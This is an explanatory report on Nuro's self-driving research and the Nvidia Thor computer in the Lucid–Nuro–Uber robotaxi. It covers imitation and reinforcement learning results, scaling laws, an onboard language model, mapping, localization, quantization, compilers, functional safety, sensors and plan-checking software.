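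SAC is a better comparison for judging whether imitation helps. CIMRL made modest gains over it, with 7% fewer collisions and 12% fewer departures from the road, although SAC stayed closer to the human's path. The paper also discusses BC-SAC, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning in a single training objective, but its tables omit that method. Without that comparison, the claim to "state-of-the-art" results is hard to accept. CIMRL also still collided in about one in six simulated runs, which is far too often for use on real roads.

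The second test is closer to Nuro's own driving. The engineers trained CIMRL on hundreds of thousands of real and synthetic scenes and evaluated it on 30,000 others chosen for their difficulty. They compared it with a behaviour-cloning planner and also tried adding backup paths from hand-written rules to the candidates.

| Method | Collisions | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 100 |
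| CIMRL choosing among cloned paths | 82.22 | 54.54 |
| CIMRL with hand-written paths added | 87.64 | 16.98 |

The paper gives these numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly relative to the cloned planner's score, since that planner can hardly have crashed and got stuck in every scene. If so, CIMRL cut collisions by about 18% and cases of getting stuck by about 45%. With the hand-written paths, the cut in cases of getting stuck rose to 83%, but a third of the improvement in collisions was lost. Booher and colleagues suggested that a longer list of paths makes exploration harder.

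So the learned system did better when engineers kept some rules, at least for getting the car moving again. Although Nuro was replacing hand-written driving decisions, the rules supplied options that the learned generator had missed.

The collision figures are also hard to interpret because the other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did. If the car braked earlier than the original driver had, the vehicle behind might hit it. Some collisions were therefore unavoidable, and the relative figures don't show how many remained.

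The results under the paper's "Real World" heading come from simulation. Booher and colleagues wrote that this evaluation gave them the confidence to run CIMRL on public roads. They published no mileage, collision rate or count of interventions from those drives, so the paper doesn't show how well CIMRL drove Nuro's vehicles.

### Larger models and more data

Whatever the training method, Nuro had to decide how large its networks should be and how much data to collect. Researchers on language models had found that errors fall in a regular way as both increase, a pattern called a scaling law. A common form is

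L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

Yao, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *ML Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to two parts of Nuro's system: perception and the "behaviour" model, which deals with how road users move. They varied model size and the length of training and fitted a function L(N, D) to the results. They then traced the best score achievable with each amount of computing. Engineers can use such a curve to estimate the right size for a model before training it.

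The returns from extra data shrink quickly. If error is proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of data, reducing error by 5% takes about two thirds more data, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times as much. Outside Nuro, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the same question with datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. It included both open-loop and closed-loop tests, which matters because CIMRL had shown that their results can differ widely.

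A larger network takes longer to run, which limits a car in a way that it does not limit a data centre. In the pedestrian example, the car had less than four tenths of a second to spare. Nuro (2024) reported in its second-quarter release notes that it had cut the delay in its main perception model by up to 15% and the model's use of the graphics processor by almost 40%. Nuro also used FTL, its own compiler, to make models run faster in the car.

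The same notes record a 50% improvement on unprotected manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic, and a 30% improvement on a set of scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Nuro made these gains by retraining its behaviour model with data from the latest perception software. It tested the model on its own collection of difficult scenarios, and the notes do not define the measure or give the starting point. The results support the claim that better perception data helped, but they do not show how often the car still made mistakes.

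### A language model that comments on the driving

Even with more driving data, the data may never cover every odd event, such as a mattress in the road or a man directing traffic in a costume. A language model's training text describes many events that no test car has encountered. *LAMBDA* (Arbabi, Yao and colleagues, May 2024) describes a language model that ran in real time on the computer in Nuro's test vehicles, without a remote connection.

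The rest of the driving system supplies LAMBDA with the car's recent movement and route, the features of nearby road users, and information from the map and perception software. A second network, which Nuro had trained on hundreds of millions of driving examples, converts these inputs into tokens, the units a language model processes. Nuro then trained the combined model on questions and answers about driving scenes, some labelled by people and some automatically.

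Passengers could ask LAMBDA questions on a tablet, the main one being "What are you doing, and why?" In one demonstration, the car stood still at a green light, and LAMBDA correctly explained that a line of traffic was blocking the way. Its answers could also refer to each road user by the identification number the perception software had assigned, so an engineer could check which of two cyclists an answer referred to.

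Other software drove the car, so LAMBDA's explanations of why the car acted as it did were interpretations of that software's decisions. They could be plausible but wrong about the real cause. Nuro showed examples of good answers from LAMBDA but did not give an accuracy rate.

Arbabi and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles to letting the language model control the car instead of only commenting on the driving. The model would have to notice every detail that mattered. The system would also have to turn the model's reasoning into a precise path quickly, and a sentence such as "give the cyclist more room" doesn't specify how much room or for how long. Language models sometimes invent facts, so other software would have to block unsafe decisions. A passenger's words could also be a security risk if they reached the model unfiltered.

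Nvidia later connected language and control more directly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces both reasoning about cause and effect and a driving path. A separate component ensures that a car can physically follow the path. Alpamayo is also the name of the Nvidia software that Bolt chose for its Lucid robotaxis.

### Maps that go out of date

Self-driving companies have long relied on high-definition maps, which record kerbs, lane lines, crossings and traffic signals to within centimetres. The map gives the car information about a junction before its sensors can detect it. But people have to label the map and correct it when the road changes. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, warned that a service in a quiet area might never earn back the cost of this work.

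A car could instead detect the lanes using only its sensors. That removes most of the labelling, but the sensors cannot detect lanes hidden behind a lorry or a hill. Nuro tried combining the two approaches in a network that takes in an old map and live sensor data and produces a corrected map. Ideally, the network keeps the old map where it is still right and uses the sensor data where the road has changed.

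Real changes are too rare to provide enough training examples, so the engineers made artificial ones by moving or altering lines on good maps. From its years of mapping, Nuro had both old and current maps of places that had changed, so the engineers could test whether a model trained on artificial changes also worked on real ones.

When a kerb had moved slightly or had been labelled badly, the network's corrected map was at least as accurate as the old one. The network did much worse with a rebuilt junction or a new central reservation, where it often reproduced the old map or gave muddled output. Bateman and colleagues thought the old map had been right so often in training that the network learned to rely on it more than on sensor data.

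This failure matters because a new barrier in the middle of the road is the kind of change a car has to notice. In 2024, the method could reduce routine map maintenance but could not replace it. Nuro would still need people to update the map after major roadworks, which affects how quickly it could enter a new city.

### Finding the car from aerial data

A self-driving car can use a map only if it can locate itself on it accurately. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres on each side, so a position error of one metre would put it over the line. A heading error of half a degree misplaces a kerb 50 metres ahead by about 44 centimetres. *Evaluating Global Geo-alignment for Precision Learned Autonomous Vehicle Localization using Aerial Data* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes 0.3 metres and half a degree as the accuracy that city driving requires.

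Companies usually send their own vehicles to map every street. Yang and colleagues, all at Nuro, instead used aerial photographs from the US Department of Agriculture and models of surface height from the US Geological Survey (Yang 2025, *Learned Localization*).

One of the system's two networks turns the car's lidar measurements into a simplified picture of the ground from above, and the other does the same with the aerial data. The software slides and rotates one picture over the other to find the best match, which gives the car's position and heading. Satellite positioning provides a rough starting point, so the software only has to search nearby.

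Earlier systems that used aerial data had errors of around a metre. Yang and colleagues traced much of this error to the training data. Even after careful correction, satellite-derived positions did not line up exactly with the aerial data, so the networks learned from slightly wrong positions.

They tried two ways to fix this before training. The first cuts the aerial map into tiles and moves each tile to fit the lidar data. It also penalises differences in how neighbouring tiles move, because otherwise a road could break where two tiles meet. The second leaves the aerial map alone and corrects the car's recorded positions to fit it. Both use a method that repeatedly pairs up nearby points in two 3D shapes and shifts one shape to bring the pairs closer together.

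In tests on 1,600 kilometres of driving, the localization error was below 0.3 metres and half a degree. This is the clearest measured success in Nuro's published research from the period, because it meets a target in real units rather than showing a percentage improvement over an earlier version. The method could also cut the cost of expansion, because the aerial data already exist and are in the public domain. It does not solve the problem of changing roads, because an aerial photograph goes out of date like any other map and will not show a barrier that workers put up last week.

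### Sirens and freeways

Microphones can pick up an ambulance's siren while a building or bus still hides the vehicle from cameras and lidar. Nuro published a post on siren detection in November 2025, two months before the robotaxi's unveiling. Siren detectors generally use microphones and a neural network trained to recognise the siren's rise and fall in pitch. With several microphones, software can also estimate the siren's direction from differences in when the sound reaches each one. For two microphones 1.5 metres apart, the difference is at most about 4 thousandths of a second, and echoes from buildings can easily distort the measurement.

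Freeways normally have no pedestrians, but traffic moves faster. At 65 mph a car needs about 106 metres to stop under firm braking, more than twice the distance at 45 mph. On a freeway, stopping in the lane when the software is unsure can cause a serious crash, though it may be acceptable on a quiet street.

Nuro began driving at 65 mph in the second quarter of 2024, using a Prius in Mountain View, California, at first to collect data. It planned to add lane changes and ramp merging in the second half of the year. In September 2025, the company published the post *Unlocking Freeway Autonomy*.

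Waymo's experience suggests how long the remaining work can take. According to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), Waymo tested on freeways with employees and their guests for more than a year before offering freeway rides to some paying customers in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup. Nuro's permit allows driverless tests of the Gravity only up to 45 mph, so those tests do not cover normal freeway speeds.

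## The Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor computer, chosen in 2024

Nuro's models have to run on a computer in the car, fast enough for their output to be useful. Nuro chose Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor as that computer in March 2024, 16 months before it announced a robotaxi that would use it.

### Why the computer has to be in the car

A self-driving car collects too much data to send elsewhere for processing. A car with 14 cameras, each taking 30 8-megapixel pictures a second, produces almost 3.4 billion pixels a second. At 12 bits a pixel, that is about 40 gigabits of raw data every second, before counting lidar and radar. A mobile connection can carry only a small fraction of this, and in a tunnel it may carry nothing.

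Delay is just as serious a problem. At 45 mph, the limit for Nuro's driverless tests, a car covers about 20 metres a second. During a delay of 100 milliseconds it travels

20.1 m/s × 0.1 s ≈ 2 m

If firm braking would have stopped the car just short of a pedestrian, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 9 mph with the same braking and 2 metres less room.

The computer also has to be consistently fast, not just fast on average. Nvidia's *Accelerating LLM and VLM Inference for Automotive and Robotics* lists "minimal and predictable latency" (the time from input to output) among the needs of software in cars. If a computer usually responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300, the car will sometimes start braking 5 metres late, and its engineers can't predict when.

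Nvidia estimates in its safety report that fully autonomous driving needs up to 100 times as much computing power as advanced production cars have. Nvidia sells the computers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Nuro's choice and Thor's late arrival

In its announcement, Nuro (2024) said that Thor would let it combine sensor processing, driving software and safety-critical functions in one central unit reliable enough for mass production. Nvidia would supply networking hardware as well as the computer. Nuro also mentioned plans to license its system to carmakers, six months before it made licensing its main business. Thor suited those plans because carmakers were already adopting it. Nvidia (2024) named BYD, XPeng and others as Thor customers on the day of Nuro's announcement.

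Cars with Thor were not yet on sale. Nvidia had unveiled the chip in 2022 for carmakers' 2025 models, according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE Thor Strikes AI Performance Balance*. In March 2024 the company still expected it in production vehicles "as early as next year".

Carmakers seem to have been planning for an earlier date. In *Nvidia’s Thor chip setbacks test automaker confidence, opening doors for rivals*, carried by KrASIA, the Chinese business publication 36Kr reported that mass production had slipped from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that only an entry-level version would be ready even then. Gao and Li, in *XPeng, Nio abandon Nvidia Thor chip amid rumored production delays*, repeated 36Kr's explanation that the chip had architectural problems and reported that XPeng had dropped Thor from its 2025 models. According to KrASIA's *From dominance to doubt*, Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker,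 delayed the release of its revised L series from March to May 2025, and a supplier blamed the late chip.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed industry sources, and a start in mid-2025 would still have met Nvidia's public dates. But the accounts agree with one another, and XPeng's withdrawal would be hard to explain if the chip had been on time. By August 2025, Robotics & Automation News (2025) listed five suppliers offering production computers based on Thor, including Continental and Magna.

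We don't know whether the delay held Nuro up. Nuro had planned to begin testing its Thor-based system in 2024, and chip companies often give developers samples before mass production. Lucid did not plan to start producing the robotaxi until late 2026, so Nuro could wait longer for the chip than a carmaker with a model due in the spring.

### Thor beside Orin

Thor is a system-on-a-chip, which combines several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon. Its central processor (CPU) runs ordinary step-by-step programs, and its graphics processor (GPU) performs the huge number of similar multiplications that neural networks require. Other circuits turn raw camera signals into usable images and compress video.

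The table compares Thor with Orin, the chip it replaces. The figures come from Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, the safety report, and Nvidia's introduction to the Thor developer kit, a boxed computer for engineers. INT8, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats, and the digits show how many bits each number uses.

| | Orin | Thor |
|---|---|---|
| GPU design | Ampere | Blackwell |
| CPU | 12 Arm Cortex-A78AE cores | 14 Arm Neoverse V3AE cores |
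| Estimated CPU performance | 1 | 2.3 |
| INT8 operations per second | Up to 254 trillion | Up to 1,000 trillion |
| FP16 operations per second | Not listed | 500 trillion |
| FP8 operations per second | Not listed | 1,000 trillion |
| FP4 operations per second | Not listed | Up to 2,000 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 to 205 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Camera image processing | 1.85 billion pixels/s | 3.5 billion pixels/s |
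| Network input, including lidar and radar | Up to 30 Gb/s | Up to 76 Gb/s |
| Power of developer kit | Not listed | 350 W |

Thor's image processor was just fast enough for the 14 cameras in the earlier example, but Orin's was too slow. The chips differ least in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. Thor has almost four times Orin's INT8 speed but only about a third more bandwidth.

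The 350-watt figure covers the whole developer kit, so it is only a rough guide to a production computer's power use. At that rate, a computer would use 3.5 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour shift, enough to drive an efficient electric SUV about 10 miles. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which the car has to remove. Nvidia (2025) rates the in-vehicle kit for temperatures only up to 45°C, which the inside of a parked car can easily exceed in summer. Production computers come from specialist suppliers and have to withstand harsher conditions.

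### Why 2,000 trillion is not eight times 254 trillion

Thor is 3.9 times as fast as Orin in INT8, the 8-bit format for which Nvidia lists both chips. The largest figures for each chip differ by a factor of about eight, but they are not directly comparable because Thor's 2,000 trillion operations per second use 4-bit numbers, while Orin's 254 trillion use 8-bit numbers.

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, because the same circuits and memory can handle twice as many numbers. It also makes each number coarser, since eight bits can represent 256 different values and four bits only 16. Storing a trained model in fewer bits is called quantization, and it introduces small errors throughout the network.

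Nvidia's software limits these errors by dividing the model's parameters into small blocks and giving each block its own scale. The positive values in Nvidia's 4-bit format are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.6, a scale of 0.1 lets 6 represent it. The format then rounds a parameter of 0.47 to 0.4, because the next value up is 0.6. In 8 bits, the same parameter would be off by about 0.002 at most. If the block shared its scale with another block containing a parameter of 60, the 4-bit format would round both 0.47 and 0.6 to zero.

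Nvidia describes the loss of accuracy from its 4-bit format as minimal. For a driving model, it also matters which outputs change, because an average over thousands of images can hide a few missed pedestrians. Nuro would have to test each model again after quantizing it.

In its 2025 document, Nvidia also advertises that Thor has more than 20 times Orin's peak floating-point speed. Orin has no 4-bit floating-point format, so the comparison must be between Thor's 4-bit speed and Orin's speed in a more precise format. The comparison fairly describes the two maximum speeds, but engineers who moved a model to Thor without changing its number format could not expect it to run 20 times as fast.

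The headline figures probably also assume a "sparse" model, in which engineers have set many of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. For Jetson Thor, the version of the chip for robots, Nvidia lists 2,070 trillion FP4 operations a second for sparse models but 1,035 trillion for "dense" ones, which lack those zeros. The figures for the car version almost match Jetson's sparse ones. If Nvidia counted them in the same way, a dense model could reach only about half the speeds in the table.

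### How long it takes to read a model

A processor can't use a parameter until it has fetched it from memory. For a large model, fetching may take longer than the arithmetic. The shortest possible time to read the whole model once is

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

For a model with one billion parameters on Thor, at 273 GB/s, this gives:

| Format | Size of model | Time to read once | Distance at 45 mph |
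|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2 GB | 7.3 ms | 15 cm |
| INT8 or FP8 | 1 GB | 3.7 ms | 7 cm |
| FP4 | 0.5 GB | 1.8 ms | 4 cm |

Real times would be longer, since other programs share the memory and no computer reaches its peak bandwidth all the time.

These delays are small for a model that needs one pass per decision. Language models are slower because they produce text one token at a time and normally read all their parameters for each token. Nvidia's software for Thor supports the language model Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB in FP4, so each token takes at least 15 milliseconds. A 40-token explanation of the road ahead would take about 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 12 metres. Nvidia's software can shorten this time with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model or component drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

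Networks that process camera images make better use of Thor's arithmetic because they read each parameter once and apply it to many parts of the picture. If a one-billion-parameter network divides the images into 4,000 patches and does two operations per parameter for each patch, it needs 8 trillion operations. At the advertised INT8 speeds, that takes 8 milliseconds on Thor and 31 on Orin. The new chip would therefore speed up Nuro's perception much more than its text generation, unless Nuro also moved its language models to a smaller format.

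### Nvidia's software and Nuro's

Between the chip and the driving software are several layers, which Nvidia offers as a package:

- DriveOS is the operating system. It comes with tools such as CUDA, which lets programs use the GPU, TensorRT, which prepares trained networks to run on it, and NvMedia, which handles camera input.
- DriveWorks, which sits on top of DriveOS, contains ready-made functions for reading sensors, recording data and exchanging signals with the vehicle.
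- The application layer is the driving software itself, from perception to control.

Nvidia's *Ready to Roll*, published in September 2024, confirms that the Nuro Driver runs on DriveOS. If Nvidia supplies only the lowest layers, as Schwarz told Dickmann, the robotaxi would not use Nvidia's sensor functions, or at least would not need them.

In practice, the division between Nuro's software and Nvidia's is less clear. Nuro has advertised jobs on a team that writes device drivers and the software that lets its sensors and computers communicate, so some of the drivers are Nuro's, probably those for sensors that Nvidia does not make. Nuro's published method for preparing its models also uses Nvidia's TensorRT.

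The same team builds a layer meant to hide the differences between kinds of hardware, which fits Nuro's wish not to depend on one chip supplier. Arm, which designed Thor's CPU cores, says all the computing in the Nuro Driver will use Arm designs in future. Several chipmakers license those designs, so Nuro would still have a choice of suppliers.

The development version of DriveOS's Linux system lets engineers log in, record performance and search for faults. Nvidia disables these functions in the production version and adds protection against intruders. A robotaxi open to the public would need that protection, so Nuro's own software would have to record the data its engineers needed to investigate an incident.

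### Fitting trained models to the computer

Engineers train a network on computers in a data centre, using software that describes it as a series of layers, or mathematical steps. A compiler translates this description into instructions for a particular processor and makes them faster where possible, for example by merging two steps into one. Boubezari, Yu and colleagues (2024) explained in *FTL Model Compiler Framework* that no commercial compiler handled all the kinds of model Nuro used, so Nuro built FTL ("Faster Than Light"), a framework that can use several compilers on one model.

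FTL first converts the model into ONNX, a common format for neural networks, and then into its own format. It goes through the layers in execution order and collects them into a segment. When it reaches a layer that the intended compiler does not support or is known to handle badly, it closes the segment and starts another. FTL sends each segment to a suitable compiler and joins the results into a single program.

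If TensorRT couldn't process layer 61 of a 100-layer network, FTL would send layers 1 to 60 to TensorRT, use another tool for layer 61 and return to TensorRT for the rest. Boubezari and colleagues had this problem with scatter-reduce max, an operation that Nuro's previous compiler supported poorly. They inserted the existing GPU code for it from PyTorch, a widely used training framework.

Engineers can also write their own rules for part of a model. If a compiler speeds up the network but changes its outputs without warning, they can isolate the segment responsible and run it with 32-bit numbers, leaving the rest in a faster format.

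Moving one vision model from an older compiler to FTL cut its latency by 40%. If the model had originally taken 100 milliseconds, a car at 45 mph would have travelled 80 centimetres less before the model produced its result. Boubezari and colleagues published only the percentage, so the real saving could be much smaller.

FTL can also spread a model over several GPUs. Nuro had been replacing separate networks for each sensor with one network that did several jobs, which used less computation in total but could outgrow a single GPU. An engineer marks where the work should move to another GPU, and FTL handles the transfer. The latency of Nuro's perception detector fell by about 27% after this change.

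The fall in latency suggests that some parts of the network ran at the same time or that images had been queuing for a busy GPU. Splitting a network between two GPUs does not always reduce latency. If the second GPU has to wait for the first to finish, the pair can process more images an hour, but each image takes as long as before.

The last technique is to release urgent results early. Models normally release all their outputs when the whole calculation ends. FTL lets engineers give each output a priority, then computes the important ones first and releases them immediately. If a model takes 60 milliseconds but has located the obstacles ahead after 35, the planning software can start 25 milliseconds sooner. At 45 mph, the car travels half a metre in that time.

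Boubezari and colleagues reported all this in March 2024, so the 40% and 27% figures come from Nuro's earlier computers, not Thor. The compiler's general method should carry over, particularly since TensorRT also prepares models for Thor, but the multi-GPU gain may not, because a Thor chip contains only one GPU. Nuro could spread a network in this way only if the car had at least two Thors or another GPU.

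### What functional safety requires

The computer must be reliable as well as fast. Functional safety means preventing hardware or software faults from causing unreasonable danger, and the main standard for it in cars is ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The ratings run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A robotaxi has no driver to correct a steering or braking fault, which moves many hazards towards ASIL D.

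A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, so its driving system must keep working after a fault, as Nvidia's safety report points out. A computer that just detects its own failure and shuts down would not be enough, because the car might be in the middle of a junction.

Thor's developer kit has a separate safety microcontroller, made by Renesas. Such a chip can typically monitor the main processor and respond if it fails. Nvidia also uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated parts, to keep failures elsewhere from reaching the vehicle controls. For example, a crash in the passenger screen's software should not affect braking. Isolation cannot help if the whole chip loses power, so a Level 4 car needs backup equipment that can take over.

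DRIVE Hyperion is Nvidia's reference design for self-driving cars. Hyperion 10 has two Thor chips, 14 external cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors, four interior cameras and a microphone array, according to Nvidia's product page. The page lists one lidar, but Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* lists three. The previous version, Hyperion 8, used two Orin chips and supported automation only up to Level 3.

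Nvidia says the two Thors share a single board and that this arrangement provides the redundancy Level 4 needs. Whether it does depends on what else the chips share. If they shared a power supply, both would stop when it failed, so the board needs separate supplies or some other protection.

### What the certificates cover

Nvidia's wording about safety standards varies from page to page, and a product designed for a standard has not necessarily passed an assessment against it. Nvidia's introduction to the developer kit says Thor is "developed for" ASIL D and that DriveOS 7, the version that runs on Thor, is "targeting" that level. The Hyperion product page uses the word "capable", while Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* states that Hyperion's computers, sensors and safety mechanisms meet all ASIL D requirements.

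The outside assessments are narrower:

- In January 2025, Nvidia announced that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its engineering processes for cybersecurity. It also said that DriveOS 6.0, the version before Thor's, conformed to ASIL D, but the certificate was still pending.
- In February 2026, a Dutch laboratory completed a security evaluation of Nvidia's hypervisor on Orin, as sec-certs records. The evaluation dealt with keeping programs isolated from one another and did not cover Thor.
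- In June 2026, Nvidia described Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, as certified and compliant with ASIL D. We don't know whether the robotaxi uses it.

Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether other companies' software and systems on its computers meet safety standards. A US accreditation body has approved the laboratory, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in its customers' products reaching the road.

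Even a complete set of ASIL D certificates for Thor and DriveOS would not show that the robotaxi drives safely, because Nuro's network could fail to recognise a pedestrian while every chip worked perfectly. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers such dangers, which arise without any malfunction. Nuro has to deal with them in its own software and testing, whichever computer it buys.

### How many Thors the robotaxi has

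The companies have not disclosed how many Thor chips the robotaxi carries. Nuro's robotaxi page lists Thor without a number. The January 2026 announcement, as published by Autonomous Vehicle International, describes Thor as "part of the Nvidia Drive Hyperion platform". The robotaxi could therefore have two chips, as Hyperion 10 does, but Nvidia lets customers configure Hyperion's computers and sensors, so the number may differ.

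Other sources also leave unclear how many Thor computers the robotaxi has. Automotive Dive reported in 2025 that Nuro's platform used Thor chips, in the plural, delivering up to 2,000 trillion operations a second. That figure matches either one Thor in FP4 or two in FP8. InsideEVs' *Lucid Plans To Beat Tesla At Self-Driving Cars* mentions two Thor computers, but for the Midsize cars that Lucid will sell to consumers. A Nuro job advertisement, Icehouse Ventures' *Staff Software Engineer, Onboard Infrastructure*, refers to communication between "compute nodes" in Nuro's vehicles, which suggests more than one computer but doesn't identify them.

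The robotaxi very probably has a second computer, since a Level 4 car with only one could not be relied on to stop safely if that computer failed. The backup could be another Thor or a simpler processor that can do little more than pull the car over. If Nuro does use two Thors, it could run a larger network across both, but that network would stop if either chip failed, so the car would also need a smaller network that could run on the remaining chip.

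## The driving system in the robotaxi unveiled in January 2026

Lucid, Nuro and Uber unveiled the robotaxi on 5 January 2026 at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. It stood in Nvidia's showcase at the Fontainebleau hotel until 8 January, according to CBT News' *Lucid, Nuro and Uber debut production-ready robotaxi at CES 2026*.

### A production-intent design

Lucid (2026) called the car "production intent", which means the companies plan to build this design in volume but have not started. CBT News used the stronger term "production-ready" in its headline. James (2026) reported in *Lucid, Nuro and Uber present global robotaxi update during CES* that production at Lucid's Arizona factory still depended on final validation.

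The cars Nuro was testing on the road at the time were engineering prototypes. Lucid built them in Arizona and moved them to Newark, California, where Nuro installed the sensors and other hardware, according to Hawkins in *Check out the halo on this robotaxi from Uber and Lucid*. Lucid will install this hardware in later cars on the assembly line. The change could affect perception, because a sensor that points a fifth of a degree to one side misplaces a pedestrian 50 metres away by 17 centimetres. Results from the prototypes will carry over only if Lucid and Nuro can align and calibrate the factory-fitted sensors as well as those on the prototypes.

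A screen shows passengers nearby road users and the car's planned path as it yields, slows for traffic lights or changes lanes. For this display, the driving system has to output objects and a path in a form that other software can read. A purely end-to-end model does not have to produce a list of objects.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

The sensors are split between the car's body and the "halo", a module that appears to float a couple of inches above the roof. Waymo mounts its roof sensors flush. Mounting sensors high gives them a view over parked cars, but the roof can block their view of the ground nearby. If a sensor were 5 centimetres above a roof 1.7 metres high, and 30 centimetres in from its edge, the roof would hide the ground for about 10 metres on that side. Sensors lower in the body can cover such gaps. The companies say the sensors together cover 360 degrees, but at CES they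 did not give the number of sensors or their range.

The three kinds of sensor have different weaknesses:

| Sensor | Measures well | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, lettering, traffic lights, gestures | Darkness and glare; distance only by inference |
| Lidar | Distance and 3D shape, by day or night | No traffic-light colours; fog and heavy rain scatter its pulses |
| Radar | Distance and speed, even in fog, rain or dust | Coarse outlines; speed only towards or away from the sensor |

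Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's return. A pulse takes about 333 nanoseconds to travel to a pedestrian 50 metres away and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The Gravity's lidar is solid-state, with no spinning assembly. This makes it easier to fit into bodywork, but each unit covers only part of the surroundings, so a car needs several for a full view.

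Radar measures speed from the change in frequency of the reflected wave:

v = c Δf / 2f

Here v is the speed at which the gap to the object closes, c the speed of light, f the radar's frequency and Δf the change. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 11 metres a second changes the frequency by about 5.6 kilohertz. The formula gives no speed for movement across the radar's line of sight, so a pedestrian crossing in front of the car registers as almost stationary once the software subtracts the car's own speed. Lidar and cameras can detect that movement by tracking the pedestrian's position.

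Radar also has trouble separating neighbouring objects. One degree spans almost 90 centimetres at 50 metres, so a radar with one-degree resolution could merge a pedestrian with a parked car. Imaging radar has finer resolution. Nuro lists it among the Nuro Driver's sensors, but the companies mentioned only "radars" when they described the robotaxi.

Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for the Texas emergency services, says its vehicles can drive themselves by day or night, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. In heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice, they have to come to a safe stop. Radar works in heavy fog, but it cannot detect the color of a traffic light, so a car that has lost its cameras and lidar should not keep driving. Radar is mainly useful here as a safety margin when the weather gets worse during a trip.

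Nuro chooses the sensors by simulating which parts of the surroundings each one covers on a particular vehicle, Schwarz told Dickmann. It then looks for the smallest set that covers the operational design domain. Nuro trains its perception models on data from the various sensors it has used over the years, so that they don't depend on one camera's colours or one lidar's scan pattern. This should make recordings from the delivery pods and Priuses useful for the Gravity, although Schwarz gave no measurements of how much accuracy a model loses when the sensors change.

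In 2024, Nvidia said the next Nuro Driver would also have microphones to detect sirens and equipment to clean its sensors. The companies did not mention either at CES.

### From sensor data to a driving plan

Schwarz, Ferguson and Nuro's website each describe part of the hybrid architecture. Put together, their descriptions suggest this sequence:

1. The end-to-end model takes in sensor data and produces a driving plan, which is a path with a speed at each point.
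2. The system also outputs a readable list of objects, with a class for each one (such as pedestrian or lorry) and a track of its movement.
3. Other software checks the plan against the positions of road users and against traffic rules.
4. If the plan passes, control software turns it into steering, braking and acceleration.

The parallel autonomy stack runs beside this sequence as a backup.

Engineers often get a plan and a readable list from one network by training it on several tasks at once. The network's total error might be

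L = L_plan + λ₁ L_objects + λ₂ L_tracks

where L_plan measures how poor the plan is, and the other two terms measure mistakes in the objects and their tracks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each kind of mistake counts. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the total, so the parts that process images learn to support good driving as well as correct labels. Nuro may use a different formula.

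This arrangement avoids the main drawback of a modular system, because the plan can use details that the list of objects leaves out. But a correct list is then weaker evidence that the plan is sound, because the network might list a cyclist correctly and still give the cyclist too little weight when it chooses a path. Engineers therefore have to test the plans as well as the perception, and Schwarz said Nuro tests both.

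### Checks on distance and traffic rules

Ferguson described the checks to Hawkins as "sanity checking". They are meant to keep the car from getting too close to pedestrians or other vehicles and from breaking traffic rules. Ferguson presented them as a benefit of Nuro's long history, because the company can apply lessons from its older, more rules-based systems to its newer learned ones.

A distance check can be simple. For each road user i, the software finds the smallest gap between the planned path and that person's predicted track, and requires

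min over t of ‖x_car(t) − x_i(t)‖ ≥ d_i

where x_car(t) and x_i(t) are the two positions at time t and d_i is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the network planned to swerve around the pedestrian in the earlier example and would pass 60 centimetres from the cyclist. If the limit were one metre, the check would reject the plan, however good the network had rated it.

The predicted track is the difficult part of the check. A pedestrian can walk almost 3 metres in two seconds, far enough to get from the pavement into the lane. The car could hardly drive along a busy street if the check allowed for everything a pedestrian might do, but allowing only for the most likely movement would add little protection against unexpected ones.

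False alarms limit how strict the check can be. If the software examines ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, a car would brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. A fleet of 100 cars would do so about 36 times an hour.

The check's effectiveness also depends on its inputs. If it uses only the main model's list of objects, it cannot protect a pedestrian whom the model has missed. A check that builds its own obstacle map from lidar data could still stop the car. Neither Ferguson nor Schwarz said which kind Nuro uses.

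They also did not say what happens after the software rejects a plan. It could choose another path, slow the car along the same path, or hand control to the backup system. Each response carries different risks. For example, hard braking may prevent a collision ahead but cause one behind. Outsiders can't judge how much the checks contribute to safety without knowing the limits, what happens after a rejection, and how many plans are rejected.

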